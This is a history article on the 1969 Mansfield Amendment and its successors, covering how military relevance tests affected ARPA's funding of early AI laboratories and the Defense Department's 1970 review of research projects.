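# The Mansfield Amendment, military relevance tests and the funding of AI research

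## Why did early AI research depend on the US military?

The Mansfield Amendment was a clause in a 1969 US defense law that barred the Department of Defense from paying for research that had no direct relationship to a military function. A few years later, the department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) began to press artificial intelligence (AI) laboratories for results that the armed services could use. Congress made the first decision and ARPA's management made the second, on different terms, though popular accounts often treat them as a single cause of an "AI winter", a slump in money and interest that supposedly lasted from about 1974 to 1980. Both decisions mattered to AI because most of the field's money came from the Department of Defense. Today, national-security agencies and government institutes similarly fund part of the research on preventing serious harm from AI systems.

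AI research tries to make computers do things that take intelligence in people, such as proving theorems, understanding speech or planning a series of actions. The field took its name from a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, for which the Rockefeller Foundation paid $7,500. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of federal support for computing, researchers at Bell Laboratories and IBM nurtured the earliest work and gave young academics credibility they might otherwise have lacked.

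Industry's interest did not last. John McCarthy, the workshop's main organizer, said in an interview that IBM ended its AI work in 1959 (Aspray, 1989, *An Interview with John McCarthy*). He had heard that the company thought machines as smart as people were bad for its image.

The US military funded AI research from the start, in small amounts. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic, almost entirely with Air Force funds at the RAND Corporation, a research institute set up by the Air Force. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), McCarthy and Marvin Minsky started their AI project in the late 1950s by asking the head of a military-funded electronics laboratory for a room, a keypunch and two programmers. AI was not unusual in relying on this support. Military agencies supplied about 80% of all federal research and development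 money in the 1950s, according to *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, an article by the computing historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM.

### ARPA and its computing office

The US government created ARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik, to guard against further technological surprises. The agency reported to the Secretary of Defense rather than to the Army, Navy or Air Force, so it was free of their established interests. It soon lost its space work to NASA and needed another purpose. Jack Ruina, who became director in 1961, turned it toward long-term research and, according to the National Research Council, valued scientific merit above immediate military relevance.

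In 1962 Ruina set up the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO) inside ARPA. The official reason was command and control, the military's term for how commanders gather information and direct their forces. Ruina wanted the office to work on the underlying problems of computing, expecting that solutions for commanders would follow. He hired the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider to run it. Licklider had argued in a 1960 paper that people and computers should work together as close partners. His successors in the 1960s (Ivan Sutherland, Robert Taylor and Lawrence Roberts) largely kept to his program, partly because each director could choose the next.

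IPTO had $15 million to spend in 1965, the largest computer research budget of any federal agency. *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO* (Kita, 2003) describes Licklider's strategy of dividing the money among a handful of organizations. Eight of the first nine that he funded in 1963 worked on something related to time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once. AI research was often funded as part of these larger projects. Project MAC, the time-sharing effort at MIT, received $25 million between 1963 and 1970. At one stage about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget, or some $770,000 a year, went to AI "with few specific objectives", according to the National Research Council.

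Four institutions received most of the funding for AI research. Minsky's group was at MIT, and Newell and Simon worked at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, which became Carnegie Mellon University in 1967. McCarthy moved to Stanford University in 1962 and founded its AI laboratory. The Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a separate contract research organization, opened an AI center in 1966 and built a mobile robot called Shakey.

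### What a program manager decided

A program manager at ARPA chose which problems to pursue, looked for people who could work on them, and decided how much money each group would get and whether to renew its contract. Only the director of IPTO and the director of ARPA had to agree. There was no peer review, in which outside researchers judge competing proposals.

The office stayed tiny. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) lists a director, a few program managers, an administrative manager and one or two secretaries, who often answered a proposal within weeks and sometimes within days. In a passage quoted by the Good Science Project, Roland and Shiman explain that a director might call a researcher and ask about their interest in doing a project for ARPA. At least three of the favored universities had generous contracts that came up for renewal every three years. The office paid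 for teams, and Taylor could not remember it ever funding one individual's work.

McCarthy's first Stanford contract shows how informal ARPA funding could be. Licklider was reluctant because the two men had been close at Bolt, Beranek and Newman, the engineering firm where Licklider had worked. McCarthy suggested sending the proposal out for review, but Licklider eventually gave him a small contract without doing so. McCarthy told Aspray that in later rounds the laboratory would submit a rather detailed proposal, but the contract would contain only a very short statement of work. ARPA never paid the full sum requested, but it never told him what to leave out. Newell remembered much the same at Carnegie: "that was our money now to go do what we wanted with."

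These recollections come from people who benefited from the system. Roland and Shiman are less enthusiastic, and write of "virtually no accountability". DARPA (the agency's name from 1972) commissioned their book and then stopped funding it. Licklider helped MIT develop the proposal for Project MAC, apparently reviewed it alone, and some years later became the project's director. Critics said this pattern left other universities short of money and excluded ideas that the favored centers did not share. Yet Roland and Shiman found no significant charges of favoritism, and even computer researchers outside ARPA's circle tended to think the results were worth the money.

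### Basic, exploratory and applied research

Funding agencies classify research by how close it is to a use. Basic research aims at understanding, whatever its eventual use. Applied research works toward a use that has already been identified. Much of early AI fits better under exploratory research, which people choose for what it may reveal, with no agreed product or user at the start. Such work can involve a good deal of engineering, as Shakey did, and still have no customer. In contracts, the opposite of exploratory research is work toward a deliverable, a result that the researchers promise in advance, with a date and often a measured target.

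In *Proposal for Continuation of the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Project*, a good example of an exploratory request, McCarthy, Samuel and colleagues (1969) asked ARPA for $1,975,859 over eighteen months. They told the agency that the full solution of the AI problem was "unpredictably far off", that they had followed many blind alleys and were still following many, and that work on robot vision and manipulation had gone slower than expected. Their goals included a theory of how to represent knowledge in a computer and a system with a camera and a mechanical arm that could build castles out of toy blocks, which they hoped to have working by 1971. The introduction mentions "potential practical applications" but no military ones. The researchers had picked these goals themselves, and nobody in the armed services was waiting for the results.

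### Why AI was expensive

An AI group needed more money than a mathematician, who could work with a small grant or none, because it needed a computer. Preferably, it would not have to share the computer with the rest of the university, since its programs used a lot of memory and its robots had to respond in real time. Digital Equipment Corporation practically gave McCarthy a minimal PDP-1 when he arrived at Stanford, but it soon proved too small. He estimated that the larger machine he wanted would cost roughly as much as employing one person for thirty years, and said that getting it was part of the reason he set up a large project.

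The 1969 budget shows that costs continued after the machine arrived. McCarthy and colleagues budgeted about $391,000, a fifth of the whole request, for equipment, rental, maintenance and outside computer time. An hour on the university's IBM 360/67 cost $500 at the day rate. Some systems programmers in the same budget earned $4,800 for six months, so nineteen hours of computer time cost about as much as one programmer's annual pay. The laboratory already had six display consoles, in use some 18 hours a day, and requested $80,000 for more.

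Costs like these favored a funder that could give large sums to a few places. Roland and Shiman write that computing power had to be highly centralized while powerful computers were so big and expensive, and that the best students and researchers went where the machines were.

### Fiscal years and authorization acts

The Stanford budget breaks at June 30, 1970, because the government's fiscal year ended that day. US fiscal years then ran from July 1 to June 30 and were numbered by the calendar year in which they ended, so fiscal year 1970 had begun in July 1969. Laboratories planned around these dates. McCarthy, Samuel and colleagues (1971) took most of the research overview in *Project Technical Report* from their proposal to ARPA for fiscal years 1972 and 1973.

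Congress controls defense spending through two kinds of law. An authorization act permits the Defense Department's programs and limits what it may spend on them, while an appropriations act provides the money. Congress can also attach conditions to an authorization act, as it did with the Mansfield Amendment in the act for fiscal year 1970. A contract that looked secure to a laboratory therefore depended on permission that Congress could change from year to year.

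### How large was ARPA's share?

Nobody seems to have kept a full account of the funding. An outline for an ARPA planning document from the spring of 1975 puts the agency's investment in AI at more than $35 million over ten years, and its share of all support for the field at "75% ?" (the question mark is in the original). It is unclear from the outline who made the estimate or whether "the field" meant only American research.

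At about the same time, Licklider wrote in *Easter Message* (1975), a long note to the heads of the laboratories, that ARPA had spent more than $50 million over more than ten years. He was running IPTO again and was in a position to know, but he wrote the note late on a holiday evening to make an argument, and he gave no breakdown.

The two totals may not measure the same thing. Both are lower bounds, the periods differ slightly, and by then IPTO's budget put AI under a wider heading, "Intelligent Systems", which Licklider may have had in mind. Earnest (1973), in *The First Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence Research at Stanford*, reported that the Stanford laboratory had spent $9.2 million of ARPA money since June 1963. That would be about a quarter of the lower total or a little under a fifth of the higher one. Either share is plausible for one of four main laboratories, so the Stanford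 figure doesn't show which total is more accurate.

The estimate that ARPA provided three-quarters of the funding is less certain than the totals, since it is a guess by someone familiar with the accounts, but it seems safe to say that ARPA provided most of the money. The National Research Council credits ARPA with the bulk of the nation's support for AI from the 1960s through the 1990s, and Haigh repeats a report that it spent more on AI than the rest of the world put together. When Aspray asked McCarthy who had worked on AI without ARPA's money, McCarthy named only IBM before 1959, Argonne National Laboratory, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory (on Air Force funds) and, later, the University of Texas at Austin. He said the first three efforts tended to involve two or three people without a computer of their own.

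The obvious alternative was the National Science Foundation (NSF), the civilian agency for basic research. It spent heavily on computing, but mostly on computers for other sciences. By 1970 it had committed $66 million to university computing centers, where physicists and chemists could run their calculations. According to the National Research Council, NSF's Office of Computing Activities had a budget of $12.8 million in 1967, of which $11.3 million went to institutional support. That left $1.5 million for everything else, a tenth of what IPTO had at the time. NSF paid for some work on pattern recognition and automatic theorem proving, but its peer review suited individual projects and was unlikely to support a large team, let alone a laboratory with its own mainframe. NSF also had to consider spreading its money around the country, which ARPA did not.

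### One buyer's idea of "useful"

AI had no product to sell in these years. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, considers this perhaps the most important reason the field was so vulnerable to changes of mind in government, along with the price of computers and the small number of laboratories. Government support could disappear quickly, as it had for machine translation. That field had also depended on military money, and its American funding dried up after a scientific panel sponsored by the Defense Department, NSF and the CIA issued a damning report in 1966.

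During the 1960s the arrangement suited AI researchers because Licklider and a few like-minded successors decided what counted as useful to the military. Licklider maintained in 1964 that AI was central to ARPA's mission, as a key to advanced command-and-control systems. On that view, theorem provers and checkers programs were useful. But this broad view of usefulness depended on a few officials with short terms of office, and while it lasted the laboratories had little reason to look for other funders. McCarthy said that he had only ever asked ARPA for money for AI.

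A relevance test requires research to serve the funder's own mission. In a field with several large funders, a laboratory that fails one agency's test can take the same proposal to another. The AI laboratories at MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and SRI all had to answer to ARPA and had no comparable funder to turn to, because NSF was not buying them computers and IBM had left the field. The 1975 outline called it "not sound" for so much of the support to come from one source. By then Congress had put a relevance test into law, and George Heilmeier, ARPA's new director, was asking which military office would pay to use the results.

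## What did the Mansfield Amendment require, and is it still law?

The Mansfield Amendment required every research project the Defense Department funded to have a direct and visible connection to a particular military function. It applied only to funds for fiscal year 1970 and is no longer law. Congress replaced it in October 1970 with a much weaker rule, which it weakened further in 1993. The 1993 version is still law and allows the department to fund any research that it considers to be of potential interest to it.

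### Mansfield's case

Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader, was a Montana Democrat and former history professor. He had doubted American policy in Vietnam since a visit there in 1962, but his public argument for the Amendment was mostly about which part of the government should pay for science. According to *Congress Requires Relevance for DOD Research*, a February 1970 news report in Physics Today, he complained that the Defense Department had spent $400 million in a year on research and development outside its mission. Under the budget request for fiscal year 1970, the department would spend $311 million on the kind of basic research that universities do, and NSF would spend $277 million. Mansfield thought that university scientists should not have to depend on the military for as much money as they got from NSF.

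Mansfield said a reasonable goal would be to cut the Defense Department's funding of academic research to a quarter of NSF's by the end of fiscal year 1971, some twenty months away. On his figures, a quarter of NSF's funding was about $69 million, so the department would have had to cut its funding by more than three-quarters. The Amendment itself gave NSF no money, and Mansfield expected the president and Congress to use those months to decide whether to give civilian agencies more. If they let total funding fall instead, he said, that "would not be a national calamity".

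The war had made military funding on campus a target of protests. Science for the People, an activist group, grew out of these protests. Its article *Resurgent Militarism in Academia* describes how scientists and students challenged military research at conferences and universities and confronted the Pentagon's scientific consultants. At MIT, protesters drove the AI laboratory to work behind locked doors and barricades, as Haigh recounts in *Communications of the ACM*.

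It is hard to tell how much the protests swayed Congress, where many members were angrier at the students than at the Pentagon. An NSF authorization act that became law the day before the Amendment cut off certain federal aid for two years to students who seriously disrupted their universities. In the spring of 1970, the House Armed Services Committee considered denying defense research money to universities that tolerated disruption. Opponents of the war and opponents of the protesters could therefore both favor less military research on campus.

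### The objections

The Pentagon at first said that nothing needed to change. The office of John S. Foster Jr., who directed defense research and engineering, wrote to Senator J. William Fulbright that the department had long supported only relevant research and that Foster did not expect "any new type of review or selection". This angered Mansfield, who replied that Congress "does not attempt to enact futile gestures". David Packard, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, then assured him that the department would comply.

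Foster sent Mansfield a fuller defense on December 4, 1969. He disputed the figures, saying that the $311 million included a lot of applied research, much of it classified, and that the department did not support more basic research at universities than NSF did. He also argued that the military could not leave such research to NSF, because defense officials followed projects closely so that they could pass on early results and change a program's goals. To do the same, NSF's staff would have to attend military briefings, program reviews and laboratory visits. Otherwise, he said, NSF would be "an unnecessary and ineffective middleman".

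This is a good argument for letting the military fund some research, but it doesn't show how much, or how far that research can be from a known use. Mansfield was willing to let the department buy research that "in the eye of a prudent and reasonable man" met a known military need. Foster wanted to support whole fields that might contribute to defense later, including oceanography, very strong materials and "some areas of mathematics and computer sciences". The House Armed Services Committee sided with Foster. In an April 1970 report quoted in Physics Today's *Confusion Mounts Over Section 203*, it called the Amendment "fraught with danger" because it harmed research that would matter to national security five to ten years later. The disagreement was largely about whether the armed forces could know their needs that far ahead.

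Many scientists welcomed the prospect of less military influence on universities. Others feared for their grants, as civilian agencies were facing budget cuts and might not be able to take over the work. Researchers who had described their projects as "pure" might now have to call the same work militarily useful to keep the money, and then defend that to militant students. The National Academy of Sciences, which the department had asked to examine the marginal projects, said it did not want to review them for relevance to a mission rather than for scientific merit.

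Minsky sided with the military funders. According to Haigh, he claimed that Defense Department money was less intellectually corrosive than Commerce or Education department money would have been. That fits with the freedom ARPA had given his laboratory until then.

### Section 203, November 1969

The Mansfield Amendment is a single sentence, section 203 of *Public Law 91-121* (1969). It barred the use of the act's money for any research project or study without a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". In the act, the U.S. Congress authorized about $7.2 billion for military research, development, testing and evaluation in fiscal year 1970, including $450.2 million for "Defense Agencies", the heading that covered ARPA.

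This was a demanding test if read strictly. "Direct" suggests that there should be few steps between the research and its use, "apparent" that an outsider should be able to see the connection, and "specific" that someone should be able to name the function. But the act did not define these words or say who should apply them. Section 203 also allowed no exceptions, whereas elsewhere in the same act Congress capped salaries at federally funded research centers but let the Secretary of Defense approve higher ones.

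The test in section 203 was also limited to funds authorized "by this Act", so it did not cover money left over from earlier years. The drafters knew how to write a broader rule, since other sections of the law, including those on research-center salaries and chemical weapons, covered money from "this or any other Act".

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, understood the limit the same way. Mansfield had said he expected its auditors to watch how the department carried out section 203, and in April 1970 he formally asked for a review. GAO's *Implementation Of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act Requiring Relationship Of Research* describes the section as a limit on fiscal year 1970 research funds.

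Defense officials nevertheless went further than the law required. By the summer of 1970 they were using the test to stop some projects paid for with money from earlier years. Grant Hansen, the Air Force's assistant secretary for research and development, told Physics Today that his service had tried to follow the intent of Congress, not just the letter of the law.

On December 2, 1969, two weeks after section 203 became law, Packard set out a procedure for applying it. Before the department approved a new project, the project's manager had to describe the work in writing, as simply as possible, and relate it to one or more military functions. If a project had no such relationship, the department had to end it in an orderly way. This procedure was the start of the relevance statement, the paragraph that explains a project's military use.

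Donald MacArthur, one of Foster's deputies, told Physics Today that some projects clearly failed the military relevance test, but that for others the answer would depend on whom you asked. He said it was very hard to connect a project to a specific military function in one step, "but I could show it in three steps".

### Section 204, October 1970

In May 1970 the House voted to drop the restriction for fiscal year 1971, which began that July. Mansfield and his allies hoped to restore it. As a compromise, *Public Law 91-441* (1970) kept a relevance test but required only a "potential relationship" to a military function or operation, and left that judgment to the Secretary of Defense.

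Most of the changes favored the Pentagon. A project now needed only a possible connection to a military function, and that function no longer had to be specific. Congress also left the decision to the Secretary of Defense, whose department wanted to spend the money. A critic who thought a project had no military use would now have to dispute the Secretary's opinion that it might have one.

The new rule was looser than the earlier one, which had applied for a single year, but it had no end date. Section 204 covered money authorized for the department "by this or any other Act", so it did not expire with the year's funds.

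The 1970 act also extended the looser test to research that defense contractors chose themselves and charged partly to the government. That provision is section 203 of the 1970 act, so "section 203" can refer to two different rules, depending on the year of the act.

Mansfield's argument about civilian science survived in section 205, in which Congress declared that the government should spend more on basic research and provide a larger share of it through NSF. This was a "sense of the Congress", a statement of opinion that did not move any money or require anyone to do so.

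### The rule in the US Code

Section 204 of the 1970 defense act was a freestanding provision until 1988, when Congress moved it into the US Code, the official compilation of permanent federal laws, with almost the same words. According to the history notes in *Research and Engineering Generally*, the chapter of the Code that now contains the rule, the 1988 text was based on section 204.

Congress relaxed the test in 1993. Since then a project has only had to be "of potential interest" to the Defense Department, and the test no longer mentions a military function or operation. The Secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force can each make this judgment for their own department's money. A January 2021 law renumbered the rule, which is now section 4001(c) of title 10. That section, *Research and development projects*, had the same wording on February 28, 2026.

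| Rule | Money covered | Who decides | What a project needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 203 (1969) | Funds authorized by the fiscal year 1970 act | Not stated | A direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation |
| Section 204 (1970) | Defense Department funds authorized by any act | The Secretary of Defense | A potential relationship to a military function or operation |
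| Current rule (since 1993) | All funds appropriated to the Defense Department or a military department | The Secretary of Defense, or the Secretary of the Army, Navy or Air Force | Potential interest to the department concerned |

### One project under the three rules

Suppose a university group asks ARPA in early 1970 for a year of funding to make its automatic theorem prover faster. The program searches for a chain of logical steps from a set of axioms to a given statement. The group plans to test it on algebra problems and has no military user in mind.

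Under section 203, the ARPA official in charge has to write a paragraph naming a military function, which might be air defense. The official could argue that faster search improves theorem provers, that better provers could check computer programs for errors, and that air defense depends on programs without errors. This is MacArthur's three-step connection. It is hard to call direct, and it would not be apparent to a senator reading a description of the algebra problems, so the project fails on a strict reading.

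The group might still get its money, because the first person to judge the project is an official who probably wants to fund it, and Foster had told Mansfield that defense needed basic research in parts of mathematics and computer science. The main risk is that an auditor or a member of Congress later reads the paragraph and disagrees. The group could protect itself by promising to check the programs of one particular air-defense system. That would probably satisfy section 203, but it would change the project and leave less time for the general problem of search.

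Under Section 204, the group does not have to change its original proposal and can leave the algebra in. A connection that takes three steps still counts as a potential relationship, even if outsiders would not find it obvious. The Secretary of Defense, or more realistically an official acting for him, only has to believe that it exists.

Under the current wording, the official does not have to consider air defense. It is enough that the department might be interested in theorem proving, for example because it uses a lot of software. If the Army is paying, the Secretary of the Army can decide this. The Code also requires a project to be necessary to the department's responsibilities in research and development, but that phrase is broad enough to cover most things a defense research office would want to do, and it is hard to think of an AI project that would fail.

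Passing the legal test does not entitle anyone to money, and an agency can always set a stricter test of its own. Section 204 was the general rule in force in 1975, when Heilmeier was asking who in the military would pay for AI results. His demand for a paying customer went well beyond what section 204 required.

### Was there another amendment in 1973?

That conclusion would need revising if Congress had tightened the rules for ARPA in the meantime, as many accounts report. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that Congress passed legislation in 1973 explicitly prohibiting ARPA from funding work without a direct relation to military needs, but he doesn't name the statute. A 2006 copy of Wikipedia refers to a "Mansfield Amendment of 1973" that limited ARPA's research funding to projects with direct military application. If these accounts are right, a test nearly as strict as section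 203 was back in force before Heilmeier arrived, and it applied to the agency that paid for most AI research.

The U.S. Congress' *Department of Defense Appropriation Act, 1974* (1974), which provided defense funding for fiscal year 1974, contains no test of military relevance. It gave the Defense Agencies $457.9 million for research and development, including "advanced research projects" that the Secretary of Defense could designate. The only kind of research its general provisions ban is research on people who are uninformed or have not volunteered.

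The history notes in the U.S. Code don't support the 1973 date either. They give the 1970 act as the source of the permanent rule and list no 1973 amendment. This is decent evidence against a lasting change to the general rule, but weaker evidence against a temporary one, because the Code would not normally include a clause that, like section 203, applied to a single year's money.

A 1973 restriction remains possible, though neither Haigh nor the Wikipedia article cites a text for it. It could be a temporary clause in the separate authorization act for fiscal year 1974, the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 93-155* (1973), which became law on November 16, 1973. "1973" could also mean fiscal year 1973, which began in July 1972, or a congressional committee could have given ARPA instructions in a report without putting them into law.

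I think a mix-up is more likely. The supposed 1973 wording refers to "direct" military application, which is close to section 203 but unlike section 204, the law by then. Haigh's chronology is also loose here, because he mentions ARPA's renaming as DARPA just after the 1973 legislation, but it happened in 1972. Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface*, a history of ARPA's computing office, dates the Amendment to 1969 and attributes the office's change of emphasis in the early 1970s to pressure from Congress and changes inside the Defense Department. Someone looking back could easily have combined the 1969 law with the pressure of the following years and given the result a date in between.

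## Which research did the Amendment end, and who took it over?

The Amendment led the Army, Navy and Air Force to disqualify 434 research projects, many of them in physics and mathematics. ARPA disqualified none, so the AI laboratories lost no ARPA contracts in the review that followed the law. NSF later took over a group of materials laboratories from ARPA, but it gave no preference to individual researchers who had lost defense money. NSF's budget for individual grants was about the same in fiscal year 1971 as in 1969.

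The best evidence about the review is the report GAO sent to Mansfield on June 23, 1970. GAO's auditors interviewed officials, compared procedures and read the files of selected projects. They did not ask the Defense Department for formal comments, so officials had no chance to dispute the findings before Mansfield received them.

### What the reviewers disqualified

The three services and two defense agencies reviewed about 6,600 basic research projects and disqualified 6.5% of them. The last two columns of the table cover only the disqualified projects that had fiscal year 1970 funding.

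| Agency | Projects reviewed | Projects disqualified | With fiscal 1970 money | Fiscal 1970 money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 1,579 | 64 (4.1%) | 14 | $0.4 million |
| Navy | 2,493 | 219 (8.8%) | 134 | $4.6 million |
| Air Force | 1,896 | 151 (8.0%) | 72 | $3.9 million |
| ARPA | 403 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defense Atomic Support Agency | 258 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | about 6,600 | 434 (6.5%) | 220 | $8.8 million |

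Physics, chemistry and mathematics accounted for 59 of the Army's 64 disqualified projects.

The sums were small. The 220 projects with fiscal 1970 money had $8.8 million, about 2% of the $379 million available for basic research that year. About $6.6 million of this had already gone to the projects or was paying for work in the military's own laboratories. The services cancelled plans to spend the other $2.2 million, or 0.6% of the year's basic research money.

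These figures understate what researchers lost, because the military usually paid for a project in installments and kept renewing it, sometimes for more than ten years. A mathematician who had received $20,000 a year since 1960 and could have expected five more years would have lost $100,000, but the 1970 figures would show a loss of only $20,000. The 72 Air Force projects in the table had received nearly $19 million in earlier years, and GAO thought that many of them would probably have received more without the law. The $8.8 million also excludes the other 214 disqualified projects, most of which were using money from earlier years.

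Nobody can say how large the full loss was. Some of these projects would have ended anyway, since defense research budgets were falling.

Two services also stopped funding whole fields. The Air Force disqualified 26 of the 27 projects in its nuclear physics program, on which it had spent about $12 million, and moved the remaining one elsewhere. In April 1970 the Navy decided to drop its programs in fundamental physics and elementary particle physics and to let most of the contracts run out.

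### No common standard

Packard did not specify in his December 1969 order how close a project's connection to a military function had to be. Later that month Foster acknowledged that detailed criteria did not exist yet. In April 1970, after the review was due to end, an official in Foster's office told GAO that there should not be detailed criteria. The office had too few staff to check every project, so it made a few spot checks and accepted the results.

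Each service therefore made its own rules. The Army's research office in Durham, North Carolina, which paid for university work in mathematics and the physical sciences, assumed that research would pass if it could improve equipment the Army relied on. In one relevance statement, the office said a project on devices controlled by flowing fluids would meet "a wide range of military hardware needs". GAO objected that such statements generally named no specific function, although Packard had asked for one.

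The Navy gave its scientific officers a list of nine functions, including navigation, weaponry and "Navy environment", and the officers worked these into their project titles and justifications. Six officials then reviewed each project in turn, and each could overrule the previous one. They could pass a project, fail it, or find that its title or stated objectives did not comply but "could be revised to meet the requirement". A project in this last category could survive with new wording and no change in the research. GAO does not say how many did.

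Reviewers often disagreed. The Durham office disqualified 28 projects with fiscal 1970 funding, and Army headquarters reinstated 14 of them because it thought Durham had been too strict. In the Navy, senior officials tended to be stricter. The first two reviewers rejected only five of 200 projects in general physics, but the Navy eventually rejected 47. The Chief of Naval Research explained that he had disqualified physics projects that were several steps away from the Navy's needs, and that how many steps to allow was a matter of interpretation. MacArthur's three-step connection might well have failed under that standard.

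The Air Force's specialist panels found 82 irrelevant projects, a group of senior officers raised the number to 95, and a special committee raised it to 202. The official in charge of Air Force laboratories then reversed about 42% of the decisions. He reinstated 73 of 88 rejected projects in astronomy and astrophysics because he thought the work could help with communications and surveillance, and because nobody on the committee was an astronomer. The Navy dropped 13 of the 31 projects GAO examined in the same field.

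Officials told GAO that with the "proper phrases" they could make nearly any research project relevant to a military mission, but that they had difficulty knowing how much relevance the law required. GAO concluded that better guidance would have produced better and more uniform results, and suggested that the White House's budget and science offices help write it. Still, one of Foster's deputies said the review had been useful because it was the first time top management had looked at the research in detail.

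### Four disqualified projects

The Army had spent about $289,000 over 16 years on research into Riemann surfaces, a 19th-century mathematical device for treating an expression with several possible values as if it had only one. The National Academy of Sciences rated the work highly, and five Army laboratories had supported the original proposal while commenting that it had no direct application to their needs. Scientific merit had been enough to get the project started and renewed, but it was not enough under section 203.

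The Navy had spent about $4.6 million over 15 years on a project that used antennas to locate and identify radio stars, objects in the sky that emit radio waves. All the Navy's disqualified projects together had about the same amount in funding for fiscal 1970. The results had some importance for new navigation systems, but the reviewer judged that they were not directly related to the Navy's needs and would require a long effort by many investigators around the world.

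The Air Force dropped a $56,801 project to develop a better rabies vaccine for Southeast Asia and other places where the disease was common. American forces were fighting in Southeast Asia at the time, so the connection to a military need was fairly clear. The review panel objected that rabies was not a uniquely military problem and that the National Institutes of Health should deal with it. The investigator already had a grant from the institutes for rabies research.

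The Navy had supported research on preventing tooth decay through diet for 14 years. Officials disqualified it because most sailors did not stay in the Navy long enough to benefit.

Reviewers rejected the research on Riemann surfaces and radio stars because it was too far from any use. They rejected the rabies vaccine research because a civilian agency was responsible for the subject, but section 203 did not include that objection. The law did not require that only the military benefit. An Air Force panel that rejected a study of social protest explained that it took the section to be aimed at research that other agencies could or should support. This interpretation was close to Mansfield's purpose but went beyond what Congress had enacted.

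### Why ARPA passed everything

ARPA read the law more broadly than the services did and put its projects through fewer levels of review. Its program managers received their instructions orally. A relevance statement had to describe the work, the broad problem it belonged to and its "specific potential military application". One application was enough. Officials did not draw up a list of military functions because they thought the function would be obvious once a manager had explained the project. ARPA's reading was close to the looser test Congress adopted that October.

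Project managers and program directors wrote the statements together, sometimes with help from the contractors whose funding was at stake. A special assistant to the deputy director checked them, and the director and deputy director read a sample. On this basis ARPA declared all 403 of its projects relevant.

ARPA's director gave the House Armed Services Committee another explanation. He testified that when he and his deputy took over, they wanted the agency to concentrate more on research that would matter to the military. In late 1967 and early 1968 they had reviewed every project in detail and told their office directors to reorient those that would not make a real difference to defense. By his account, section 203 only repeated criteria that ARPA already used, and its main effect was to make the agency put each project's relevance in writing.

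This may be partly true, but it is the testimony of an official defending his own agency, and he gave GAO no separate evidence that the earlier review had been strict. AI research does not seem to have been reoriented much. The introduction to the Stanford laboratory's 1969 proposal mentioned no military use, so if ARPA tested the work for military value, its own officials presumably made the case for that value, which they could do without changing the laboratory's work.

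From January 1970, every request for a new or extended ARPA project had to include a section on the project's relevance to the agency's mission and to a specific military function. This requirement outlasted the review, and later managers could judge the work against these written claims.

### A computing project that GAO doubted

GAO did not accept that all of ARPA's projects complied. Its auditors examined the relevance statements for 15 behavioral science projects and thought that some did not address military problems or belonged with civilian agencies. They suggested that the State Department would be a more suitable sponsor for two projects on forecasting international conflict, which had received a total of about $1.5 million.

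The largest project they questioned was a joint effort by behavioral scientists and computer experts at two universities. ARPA had given it about $4.1 million and planned to add $5.5 million. The researchers wanted to build computer tools to help behavioral scientists collect data from different sources, analyze it statistically and test theoretical models.

ARPA's relevance statement for this project was four pages long and listed many possible uses. The tools could display a map of harbors with their depths, or keep track of millions of spare parts. They might find patterns in reports of missile sites that could have predicted the Cuban missile crisis, or explain why a few fighter pilots in the Korean War shot down many enemy aircraft while others shot down none. Another suggestion was a program to search the text of pilots' debriefings for the causes of unusual losses.

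GAO objected that the project would produce methods that people might later use on military problems or on any others. In GAO's view, developing research tools for behavioral science was not the military's job, and a 1968 law had directed NSF to support the use of computers in research and education.

This case is the closest the auditors came to AI. They did not examine ARPA's AI contracts, but their reasoning would have applied equally well to a theorem prover or a robot vision program, which were also general methods with many possible users. An auditor who took the same view of the laboratories at MIT and Stanford could have recommended that NSF pay for them. ARPA's broad reading of the law protected the laboratories from that argument, at least for the year section 203 applied.

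### Effects beyond the letter of the law

About half of the disqualified projects had no fiscal 1970 money, so section 203 did not apply to the money they were spending. The Durham office decided to end 50 such projects when their current support ran out. They would have needed new money to continue, which officials could reasonably assume would come with the same condition. Congress relaxed the condition that October, too late for projects that had closed by the end of June.

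Budget cuts make it harder to say what the Amendment caused. Hansen, the Air Force's research chief, told Physics Today that the projects open to question under section 203 were worth far less than the amount his service had to cut anyway. The Air Force therefore used the section mainly to decide where the cuts would fall. If that is right, the Amendment shifted cuts from researchers with more obviously military projects to others, such as nuclear physicists, but had little effect on total Air Force research spending.

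Lee DuBridge, President Nixon's science adviser, said in Physics Today's *DuBridge, McElroy, Daddario Comment on Budget Prospects* that Congress had cut the Defense Department's money for university research by roughly $20 million from 1969 to 1970. He guessed that projects affected by the Amendment accounted for about $5 million of this. His estimate covered only universities, and he made it before the department had finished its review, so it does not conflict with GAO's $8.8 million. By either figure, the Amendment seems to have been a minor part of that year's reduction.

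Agencies that the law did not cover also applied a relevance test. According to Physics Today's *Paxton to head new NSF Division of Materials Research*, Charles Ferris, one of Mansfield's main advisers, complained in 1971 that these agencies were using relevance as their standard for general budget cuts and making Mansfield the scapegoat. Ferris had an interest in defending the senator, but Hansen had described the same practice in the Air Force a year earlier.

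The Amendment's reputation outlasted its legal force. In a 1980 speech quoted by Science for the People, the Pentagon research director George Gamota said that academics still asked him first whether it had stopped the department from supporting basic research. He told them it had not.

### One project, two descriptions

A group at Stanford studied what happened to relevance statements after the review. Glantz and Albers (1974), in *Department of Defense R & D in the University*, reported on every Defense Department contract active at the university on February 9, 1971. The 111 contracts were worth $14.1 million, and 96 were for research rather than development. The group compared the professors' descriptions of their work with short descriptions the Defense Department kept in its documentation center.

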